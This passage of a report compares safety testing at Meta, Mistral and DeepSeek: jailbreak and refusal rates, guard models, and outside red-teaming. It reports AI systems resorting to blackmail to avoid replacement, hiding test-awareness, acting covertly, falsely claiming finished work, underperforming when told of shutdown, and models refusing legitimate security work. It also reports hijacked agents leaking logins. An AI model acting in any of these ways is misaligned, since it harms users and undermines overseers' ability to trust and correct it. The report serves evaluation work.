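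The 98.0% rate is for Meta AI, which has filters that would not come with a downloaded model. The rates of 99.4% for chemical weapons and 99.6% for severe hacking requests in the report's summary are also for Meta AI.

Meta did not publish a BioTIER rate for the model by itself, and results in other areas suggest that the difference between the model and the product could be large or negligible. In 852 scenarios that asked a model to manipulate a victim, such as by talking someone into clicking a link, Muse Spark complied 68.8% of the time by itself and at most 0.4% of the time inside Meta AI. For severe hacking requests, the model by itself complied 0.2% of the time, slightly less often than the product.

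The extra protection also had a cost. Meta AI's default mode refused 30.3% of legitimate security questions, compared with 11.0% for the model alone.

### Good at hacking puzzles, unable to finish an attack

Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of them on a single try and 79.0% within ten tries, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% on a single try. Muse Spark's 79.0% exceeded the 75% threshold at which Meta's framework requires harder tests, and the results of those tests kept its risk rating at moderate.

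The security company Irregular ran some of the harder tests. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 single-skill tasks in at least one of 20 tries. Irregular also used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten scenarios in which an attacker has to break into one machine and move through a network to reach a goal. Muse Spark completed none of them in 20 tries each. According to Meta, the model sometimes got into the first machine but consistently failed to move on to others. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* confirms that the company tested the model on both sets.

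These results are good evidence that in April Muse Spark could not carry out a complete attack alone. They are weaker evidence of how much it could help a skilled person, who could handle the steps between machines and leave the rest to the model.

Meta also checked whether its testing software was lowering Muse Spark's score. Muse Spark scored 43.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to trigger known flaws in real software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.2% with the same testing software, more than the 66.6% Anthropic had reported, so Muse Spark's low score probably reflects its ability.

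### Jailbreaks and agents

StrongREJECT is a public test of whether jailbreaks obtain useful answers to harmful requests. Meta kept the 161 most serious requests and added 41 of its own. It tried each request in five stages, starting with a plain question, then published jailbreaks, two sets of more elaborate prompts, and finally an AI attacker that held conversations of up to five turns. The testers stopped as soon as an attack worked. Meta added a second AI judge because up to 30% of the apparent successes Meta reviewed had been false alarms.

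Muse Spark's attack success rate was 44.6%, meaning that at least one attack eventually worked for about 90 of the 202 requests. The rate does not measure the share of individual attempts that succeeded. It was 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Meta AI did worse than the model inside it, at 52.0%. Meta traced most of the difference to the product's instructions, which made the model more willing to comply and sometimes conflicted with its safety training. Meta had already reduced the rate from 63% by rewriting those instructions before the launch. Removing the product layer therefore doesn't always make a model less safe.

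AgentHarm tests whether a model with access to tools will carry out harmful multi-step tasks, such as fraud. Muse Spark scored 26.0%, where lower is safer, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.2% for GPT-5.4. On AgentDojo, where Meta replaced the original prompt injections with an AI attacker, 11.7% of attacks succeeded on the first try and 33.2% within five tries. Meta called these results a baseline for future products because Meta AI could use only a few tools at the time. That argument would not apply to an open model, which anyone can connect to an email account or a payment system.

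One of Muse Spark's results, on the Agentic Misalignment test, came close to the limit in Meta's framework. In this test, a model working as an email assistant learns that its company plans to replace it or change its goal, and it can protect itself only by doing harm, such as blackmail. Muse Spark did harm in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework's example limit is 50%, which is within the result's margin of error of about 5 points. Meta published that limit when it launched the model, so it may already have known the score.

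### When the model recognises a test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested ("evaluation awareness") at the highest rate Apollo had observed in any model. Muse Spark often called scenarios "alignment tests", sometimes named Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because someone was evaluating it. A model that does this may behave worse in ordinary use than its test scores suggest.

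Meta responded by searching the model's written reasoning in Meta's own tests for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. On average, it found them in 17.6% of responses to public tests but only 1.0% of responses to private ones. The model may have read about the public tests during training, or the private ones may have been more realistic.

Meta then compared responses that showed suspicion with those that didn't. It found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, or 3 of 10 by another count in the same report. The larger total seems to include tests in which the model was hardly ever suspicious. In all three, the suspicious responses were better:

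| Test | Share showing suspicion | Result when suspicious | Result otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer when it should (AbstentionBench) | 8.5% | 82% | 57% |
| Describing images that are missing (lower is better) | 7.0% | 14% | 32% |
| Obeying the right instruction in a conflict (IHEval) | 6.8% | 87% | 82% |

The effect on the overall scores is small. If *q* is the share of suspicious responses and *d* is the difference between the two groups, suspicion can have changed the average by at most

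*q* × *d*

provided that it caused the whole difference. For AbstentionBench this is 0.085 × 0.26, or about 2 percentage points. For the other two tests it is about 1 point or less.

This calculation counts only suspicion the model wrote down. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case the real effect would be larger. The groups may also differ for other reasons, since the questions that look most like tests may be easier to answer well.

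The finding casts most doubt on Apollo's own results. Muse Spark acted covertly in 8% of Apollo's tests on average, and falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks up to 30% of the time. The true rates could be higher because, as Apollo warned, it was hard to tell how much of the model's honest behaviour was genuine and how much was a response to being tested.

A model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities to avoid restrictions. Muse Spark expressed suspicion in at most 2.1% of its answers on any biology or chemistry test. When Meta told it that high scores could lead to a shutdown, its accuracy fell by about 4 points. Apollo saw larger drops in its own scenarios. Hidden ability would not change the biology rating, which was already high before safeguards, but it could affect the moderate ratings on hacking and loss of control.

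### Which tests came from outside Meta

Meta took many of its tests from universities, safety organisations and competitors. It usually ran them itself, but outside groups ran several on their own private questions. The main ones were:

| Test | Who made it | What it measures | Who ran it on Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Center for AI Safety and others | Knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking | Meta |
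| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and Center for AI Safety | Solving laboratory problems | Meta |
| BioTIER | SecureBio | Refusals on dangerous biology | Meta |
| Cybench | Stanford researchers | Hacking puzzles | Meta |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Complete attacks on networks | Irregular and Meta |
| AgentHarm | Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute | Harmful tasks by agents | Meta |
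| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | Prompt injection | Meta, with its own attacker |
| Agent Red Teaming | Gray Swan | Prompt injection | Gray Swan |
| FORTRESS | Scale AI | Resistance to harmful requests | Scale AI |
| PropensityBench | University of Maryland, Scale AI and others | Choosing harmful tools under pressure | Scale AI |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Honesty under pressure | Meta |
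| Agentic Misalignment | Anthropic | Harm to avoid replacement | Meta |
| Stealth and situational awareness tests | Google DeepMind | Ability to evade monitoring | Meta |
| Covert action and sabotage tests | Apollo Research | Deception and resistance to oversight | Apollo Research |

Scale AI is less independent than the others. Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now shares responsibility for Meta's risk ratings. Even so, some of its results were unfavorable to Meta. On FORTRESS, Muse Spark had a higher risk score (20.3) than Claude Opus 4.6 (13.0) and GPT-5.4 Pro (14.8).

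PropensityBench gives a model a safe tool and a harmful one that would work equally well, then puts it under pressure, for example by shortening a deadline. The 5,874 scenarios mentioned in the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* combine 979 situations with six kinds of pressure. Muse Spark chose the harmful tool 24.5% of the time. The university announced that this propensity was lower than that of current state-of-the-art models, but Scale AI had not tested the models that Meta used for comparison. The newest models on Scale AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.2 (34.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (52.9%), were older than those models.

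Outside testers also led Meta to make changes. A team from HandshakeAI spent about 149 hours trying to jailbreak Meta AI by hand, and 9 of its 58 attempts worked. Meta agreed that the system had failed in all nine cases and changed it. The team then retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and 2 succeeded. Gray Swan's attackers reached 66.6% of their goals against Muse Spark when they could try 100 different strategies for each goal, the highest rate among the four models Gray Swan compared. This problem was harder to fix before the launch.

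### The reports on Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1

In June, Meta added a mode called Contemplating, in which several copies of Muse Spark work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a smaller set of tests. The risk ratings stayed the same, but the refusal rate on BioTIER fell to 95.4% and the honesty score on MASK fell from 89.1% to 82.5%. Meta did not repeat the tests of hacking by agents. It assumed the new mode would add little for the same amount of computing, and noted that users could not connect it to hacking tools.

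Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July and was a much bigger change. Meta reported these results for the two versions:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved on a single try | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 0% | 0.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| BioTIER, refusals | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| StrongREJECT v2, attack success | 25.2% | 0.5% |
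| AgentDojo, attack success on first try | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |

The model became both better at hacking and much harder to misuse. Meta had rated its hacking risk before safeguards as moderate, but only three months later could no longer rule out a high risk. The model still almost never completed a full attack, while GPT-5.5 averaged 26.0% on CyScenarioBench.

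The StrongREJECT figure for Muse Spark 1.0 is 25.2% here and 44.6% in the April report. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also fell between the two reports, from 81.7% to 51.0%, so Meta probably changed the test. The drop from 25.2% to 0.5% is therefore a fairer measure of improvement than a comparison across the reports. An improvement this large on tests that Meta had used for months could partly reflect training against similar attacks. But Gray Swan's private test showed much the same pattern, with first-try attack success falling from 6.1% to 0.3%.

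In its agent tests, Meta ran version 1.1 without any surrounding defences, because outside developers would build their own products on it. Those results are more relevant to a downloaded model than Meta AI's refusal rates are. They are also relevant to Muse Spark Open (version 1.2), which probably has at least similar abilities. If so, it too would carry a high biological risk without safeguards.

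## Mistral's safety practices

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 without publishing any safety tests. It later built a moderation service and a guard model that anyone can download. By October 2026, it was training its flagship model to refuse malicious hacking requests and publishing the refusal rate.

### Mistral 7B and the optional safety prompt

Mistral released the model as a torrent, a file that users share directly with one another, so nobody could delete it from the internet. Mistral (2023) announced that people could use it "without restrictions". According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the safety researcher Paul Röttger compiled 178 questions and answers showing how readily the model discussed topics such as killing one's wife. Its refusals were inconsistent. It gave seven steps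 for attacking a woman in the street, but when a user asked how to beat his wife, it suggested seeing a therapist.

Röttger objected most to the lack of disclosure. Mistral had either not run safety tests or not released them, and he thought a well-funded company should have been open about that from the start. After he posted his results, Mistral added a note to its release page that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism".

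The following month, the paper *Mistral 7B*, by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, offered deployers an optional safety prompt. This short text, placed before the conversation, begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and tells the model to avoid harmful content. The paper reports that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe requests tried. It gives no refusal rate without the prompt, so it doesn't show how much difference the prompt made. The result also doesn't rule out occasional failures, since a model that fails 1.7% of the time would decline all 175 requests in about one test out of 20.

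The prompt lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, from 6.84 to 6.58, while Llama 2's longer safety prompt lowered it to 6.38. The paper also showed Llama 2 refusing to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, while Mistral 7B answered correctly. The safety prompt therefore reduced helpfulness only slightly, but it was optional for deployers, and a malicious user would leave it out.

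Jiang and colleagues also used Mistral 7B as its own moderator, asking it to classify each prompt as acceptable or as one of several kinds of harmful prompt. On a balanced test set, it let through about 0.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the acceptable ones. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, it would wrongly block about 44 acceptable prompts for each harmful one it caught.

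In its December 2023 documentation, Mistral wrote that its models were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. *Mixtral8x7B* (dsdanielpark, 2023) reproduces this documentation.

### The moderation service

In November 2024 Mistral began selling access to the filter used in its chatbot, Le Chat. The filter is a language model trained to classify text. According to Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation*, it was a fine-tuned version of Ministral 8B, one of Mistral's smaller models. Mistral trained it on 11 languages in particular, and it can score either a piece of text alone or the last message of a conversation in the context of the earlier ones (Mistral, 2024).

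The first version of Mistral's moderation model had nine categories: sexual content, hate, violence, dangerous and criminal content, self-harm, personal information, and unqualified advice on health, money or law. Version 2603, released in March 2026, split "dangerous" from "criminal" and added jailbreaking, for a total of eleven. Mistral offers this version free of charge, and it can process conversations of up to 128,000 tokens (Mistral, 2026). None of the categories is specific to biological or chemical weapons, so a deployer who wants a stricter threshold for those has to apply it to everything "dangerous" or "criminal".

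Mistral reported the 2024 version's accuracy in each category on an internal test set, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which Meta also used for Llama Guard. On the release page for the 2026 version, Mistral claims "strong performance" on complex multilingual data but gives no figures.

Deployers can call the service themselves or attach what Mistral calls custom guardrails to a request, with a threshold for each category. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* recommends the guardrails, which are simpler to set up. But they check only the model's input, so they would have missed the harmful answer in Meta's tiger example. To check answers too, a deployer has to send them to the service separately.

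LLM Reference's *Mistral Moderation 2603* lists the model as proprietary, with no weights released. This fits badly with Mistral's main business, because a bank that runs a Mistral model on its own machines to keep customer data in-house would have to send every message to Mistral to have it checked.

### Shieldstral

Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard model, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 4 August 2026. It handles both text and images and needs only one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory.

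A deployer writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and supplies the text or image to check. The model computes a raw score for each possible next token, and Shieldstral uses only two of them, *z*(yes) and *z*(no). It converts them into a safety score between 0 and 1:

*s* = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

By default, it flags anything that scores above 0.5. Each call can check only one question, so a deployer with ten rules must either make ten calls or use one broad question that covers all the rules less precisely.

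Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples, of which 45 million came from other groups' public text datasets. These datasets used incompatible labels, so the team combined them by turning every label into a yes-or-no question. For another 4.4 million examples, an AI model rewrote harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a similar one. The team then paired each text with questions about both rules, which taught Shieldstral to base its answer on the question and not just react to alarming content.

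The team tested this on rules it had written separately from those used in training. With public data alone, the model caught 46% of violations, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The rewritten texts raised the catch rate to 95% but lowered the share of correct alarms to 76%. The team then blended the weights of both versions with a small share of an ordinary chat model's weights. The blended model caught 86% of violations, and 92% of its alarms were correct.

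Mistral's paper *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* compares Shieldstral with other guard models by F1 score. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a model needs high precision and high recall to score well.

| Test | Shieldstral (3B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) | OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 79.8 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 99.4 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 94.5 |
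| Qwen3GuardTest, answers | 82.9 | 60.6 | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 43.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 |

Across all the text tests, Shieldstral averages 84.9%, level with OpenAI's much larger model. Mistral kept the test examples out of the training data, but Shieldstral was probably trained on similar examples from some of the same collections, which would raise its scores. The results on RTP-LX suggest that a company with users in many languages should test Shieldstral in each of them. Mistral warns that the model is less reliable on encoded text and very long documents.

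### What Mistral reports about its newer models

Documents about Mistral's main models have often focused on topics other than safety. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 model card* describes a card that covers the model's capabilities, access and pricing. The card mentions that moderation is available, but ConductAtlas found no criteria or accuracy figures for it. For Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists the training and testing data as "Undisclosed". Mistral may have run safety tests on both models, but deployers cannot evaluate any such tests from these documents.

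Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and had outsiders attack the model before it released the weights. It gave security companies, "vetted partners" and state authorities a version with reduced moderation and stronger hacking abilities. This resembles Meta's use of a helpful-only model and is the right kind of test for open weights, but it lasted at most 23 days.

The results Mistral highlighted are mostly about usefulness. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, reported that Large 4 matched other leading models at finding flaws in source code. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judged that releasing the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws. The article also reported that the security company Orange Cyberdefense planned to test the model in depth, but those tests will come too late to affect the release.

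Mistral's main safety figure for Large 4 is its 96.6% refusal rate on malicious hacking requests. The preview had scored 95%, so the extra three weeks of training improved the model's abilities without weakening its refusals. Mistral measured 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 84% for Google's Gemma-4-31B. Large 4's lead over Kimi K3 is small, and all the requests came from public test sets that any developer can train against. The figure covers only hacking, not other risks such as chemical and biological weapons.

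Mistral treats hacking ability mainly as a selling point. Large 4 solved 93% of the puzzles in Cybench, about as many as Muse Spark 1.1 and well above the 75% at which Meta's framework requires harder tests. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, both of which call for assessments of severe risk. But its launch posts present the Cybench result as an achievement and set no limit on it.

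A better argument for the release is that it added little to what attackers could already download. Large 4 scored 51% on Artificial Analysis' index of finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws, behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. These scores also count against the claim by Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

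### Enkrypt AI and other outside testers

In May 2025, Enkrypt AI (2025) published the most damaging outside test of Mistral's models. It attacked two models that accept images, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, with harmful requests, and found them 60 times more likely than OpenAI's models to produce content related to child sexual exploitation. The models also often gave detailed answers about chemical, biological and radiological weapons when they should have refused. In one case they described how to make a nerve agent persist longer in the environment.

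Mistral responded that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would examine the findings. It said it was working on such tests with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse.

A ratio of 60 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If OpenAI's models failed on 1% of the requests, the Pixtral models failed on 60%, but if OpenAI's failed on 0.1%, the figure for Pixtral would be 6%. Either would be bad for this kind of content. Experts also need to check detailed answers, since a detailed answer about chemistry can still be wrong. Enkrypt AI sells safety tools, and its report recommends safety training, guardrails and monitoring of the kind it offers, so it had a commercial reason to make the problem look large. That motive doesn't disprove the failures, and anyone with suitable hardware could rerun the weapons tests on Pixtral 12B, though the law in many countries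 limits who can test for child-abuse material.

An older result looks much better for Mistral. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* rates that model, from February 2024, "Very Good" overall, the second-best of five grades. But a model can get that grade for indiscriminate weapons while giving unsafe answers up to 12.2% of the time. The test also covers ordinary requests more than determined attacks, so a model could do well on it and badly on Enkrypt AI's test.

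*Hannibal Mistral*, a newer test posted on the forum LessWrong, found that Mistral's recent releases had improved. Its author put 30 requests from StrongREJECT to several small models and checked a sample of the worst answers by hand to confirm that they contained usable harmful content. Ministral 8B from December 2025 refused 77% of the requests, which the author considered poor. With only 30 requests, the true rate could plausibly be between 59% and 88%. Even 88% is well below the rate Mistral reports for Large 4, but the two tests used different requests and Large 4 is more than a hundred times bigger than Ministral 8B. An outside test of Large 4 on biology and child safety would be far more informative than either test.

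### Mistral's reasons

In 2023 Mistral argued that openness itself was a protection. 404 Media quotes the company calling community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". Mistral also expected open models to let public institutions and companies audit AI for flaws. Enkrypt AI's study is partly an example of such an audit, though fixes made after an audit don't reach existing copies of a model.

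Mistral's case for leaving the rules to deployers has changed less. Its *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that material a security researcher needs could do harm in a mental-health app, so no single list of harms is correct. Like Meta's version of the argument, this is a good reason to make filters adjustable but a poor one to leave the rules on nerve agents to deployers.

By late 2026 Mistral's leaders were talking mostly about access. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a US export-control order in June had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Stock said that regulated industries ask above all for "business continuity", and that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". This also makes it impossible to cut off access for criminals.

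Stock also argued that closed models refuse legitimate security work. In July, for example, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during a test, and Hugging Face's staff turned to Anthropic's models for help with the response. Those models refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open Chinese model. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they declined to do it.

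Mistral also argues that attackers already jailbreak closed models, so refusals mostly hold back defenders. That overstates the case, because a jailbreak takes effort and a provider can suspend the account that used it. A company could also give defenders a less restricted model after checking who they are, as Mistral did during the preview of Large 4. Vetted access would have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals if the checks had been completed before the breach. It would not help a customer who suddenly loses government-approved access, for whom downloaded weights are still the safer choice.

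## DeepSeek's safety practices

DeepSeek published its most detailed account of its safety work in September 2025. The account covers R1, which DeepSeek had released eight months earlier, and describes the safety training in the model's weights and the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. People who download R1 get only the training, which did little against jailbreaks. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts without the filter and 4.3% with it.

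DeepSeek's safety report accompanies the R1 paper, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The freely available version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the full report. Some of the report's benchmark scores date from April 2025, so DeepSeek can't have published it with the model weights in January.

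### Safety training in R1's weights

DeepSeek trained R1 from the base version of V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Simple programs can check answers in mathematics and code. Safety takes more judgement, so DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with labelled answers to train a separate reward model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

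DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's written reasoning as well as its final answer, while the helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer. Scoring the reasoning makes sense for safety because a reader can use harmful instructions that appear there too.

The last round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the safety and helpfulness rewards only in the final 400. It had found that longer training with such rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without getting better.

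An outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), concluded that R1 had not received extensive safety training and found some evidence that it was substantially less safe than V3. DeepSeek's own results also suggest that R1 is less safe than V3. The study also used R1 to write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 and on small models from Google and Meta.

### The filter on DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek's filter works in two steps. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to V3, along with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3 assesses whether the answer breaks any of them, and the service uses that assessment to decide whether to retract the exchange. Because this check runs after R1 answers, a user may briefly see text that then disappears.

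Some of the standards would suit almost any service, such as those against helping with weapons, drugs, hacking or fraud. Others are broader or reflect Chinese content rules. They require answers to comply with local policies, and they prohibit predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes that could cause panic and instructions for getting around network restrictions. A company outside China would probably want to rewrite several of these.

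DeepSeek printed the review prompt in full, so anyone can copy and edit it, but it did not print the keyword list. That list limits what the filter can catch, because V3 never sees a message that contains none of the keywords. If the list matches a share *k* of harmful exchanges and V3 catches a share *v* of those, the whole filter catches

*k* × *v*

With *k* at 90% and *v* at 95%, for example, it would catch 85.5%. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise that above 90%.

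DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service add a similar system and adapt the standards to their needs. It also warns that further fine-tuning could weaken the protections in the weights. Meta divides responsibility with developers in much the same way, but DeepSeek supported its recommendation with figures for the unprotected model. Copying the system would be expensive, since it uses V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A small company would more likely use a guard model such as Llama Guard or Shieldstral.

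### Results with and without the filter

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 sensitive topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o classified the answers as safe, unsafe or refused, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

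| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
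| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The filter removed about 95% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks by refusing nearly all the jailbreak prompts. With the filter on, jailbreaks worked less often than plain questions, probably because their odd wording made them easier to spot. On the plain questions, the filter raised R1's refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. All of these questions were on sensitive topics, so the figures don't show how often the filter would block ordinary users.

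DeepSeek concluded that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no such filter. The table only partly supports this. Qwen2.5 is also open-weight, and it did slightly better than GPT-4o. A filter may have helped Qwen2.5, since DeepSeek's figures for other companies' models include the effect of any filters on their services. But V3 also did far better than R1 when neither had a filter, so R1's weakness seems to come largely from how DeepSeek trained it.

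DeepSeek's conclusion that R1 handled questions about illegal activity exceptionally well also holds only for its own service, which uses a filter. With the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o1. Without it, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison.

DeepSeek also reported scores on six public safety benchmarks. R1 averaged 95.0% with the filter, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 94.6%, and 85.9% without it. The whole difference between R1's two averages comes from HarmBench, on which it scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without. DeepSeek gave only one score for each of the other five benchmarks, so the unfiltered average assumes that the filter did not affect them.

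DeepSeek attributed R1's low HarmBench score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. That can't be the only reason, because counting only R1's final answers, and not its written reasoning, raised the unfiltered score from 35.0% to 58.0%. In many cases, the harmful material was only in the reasoning, so a deployer could avoid some of this harm by hiding the reasoning from users.

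In a test across 50 languages, R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A refusal earned four points out of five, so a system that refused every question would have scored 80%.

All these tests measure whether a model gives an unsafe answer. The safety report contains no dangerous-capability evaluations, so it does not show how much R1's answers would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. DeepSeek did acknowledge that better reasoning could make a harmful plan more workable, such as one for making explosives.

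### Less safety information after R1

DeepSeek's later reports explain in detail how it trained its models but give much less information about safety. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the model's abilities with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but V3's safety scores are in the R1 paper, which came out nine months after V3.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single round of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, tool use and "human alignment". That term can cover politeness and helpfulness as well as refusals, and the description mentions no separate safety reward like R1's. DeepSeek reports that an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, surpassed GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained this version only on reasoning data, without the alignment data used for the standard version.

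*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is more than 50 pages long but has no safety section. Its evaluation chapter covers knowledge, mathematics, coding, long documents, Chinese writing, web search and office work, but includes no refusal rates, jailbreak tests or dangerous-capability evaluations. To protect the model's quality, DeepSeek says it filtered web pages to remove machine-generated and templated text, but it doesn't mention removing dangerous material.

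To finish V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then trained one model to reproduce their behaviour. It gives mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following as examples of their specialities, and one of the others could have specialised in safety. V4-Pro refuses plainly harmful requests, so DeepSeek must have either trained it to refuse or passed on refusal behaviour from another model.

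The model card for V4-Pro is just as brief on safety. DeepSeek advises people who run the model locally on the randomness setting and the context window length, but not on filters. Its advice to R1 deployers would have been equally useful here. The card also links to base versions of both V4 models, which have had no refusal training. Someone able to train a base model into an assistant could therefore do so without having to remove any refusals.

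DeepSeek published a technical report with V4.1-Flash in September 2026. In the announcement, DeepSeek covered the model's design, speed, prices and ability to process images but did not mention safety.

### Internal tests for severe risks

DeepSeek may have tested its models for severe risks without publishing the results. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) relays a South China Morning Post report, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks, including risks to public safety and social stability. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, and DeepSeek could not be reached for comment.

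This is weak evidence. An evaluation could mean months of work with biologists and security experts or a few hundred multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek had also not said publicly that it ran the tests, so it did not reach the "announced" level of adoption until its December 2026 policy. Chang and Hsiao suggest that official caution in Beijing leads companies to keep such information confidential. That would explain DeepSeek's silence even though it and other Chinese firms had made safety promises similar to Western ones (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*).

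CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has also tested DeepSeek's models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models in July 2025, two of them from DeepSeek. CAICT's tests have found serious risks in Chinese models, but most of the published results are anonymous, so deployers can't tell which apply to DeepSeek.

### Outside tests of jailbreaks and hijacking

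Outsiders found R1's weakness to jailbreaks long before DeepSeek published its own figures. In February 2025, less than two weeks after the model's release drew worldwide attention, Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that every attack in one set of tests by Cisco researchers had worked.

In September 2025, the US government's CAISI published a broader evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks covered ability and cost as well as security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

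CAISI also tested agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against agents. In a simulated environment, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those running on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on users' login details.

Like Enkrypt AI's figure for Mistral, this ratio comes without the underlying rates. The American rate can't have been much above 8%, since 12 times 8% is 96%.

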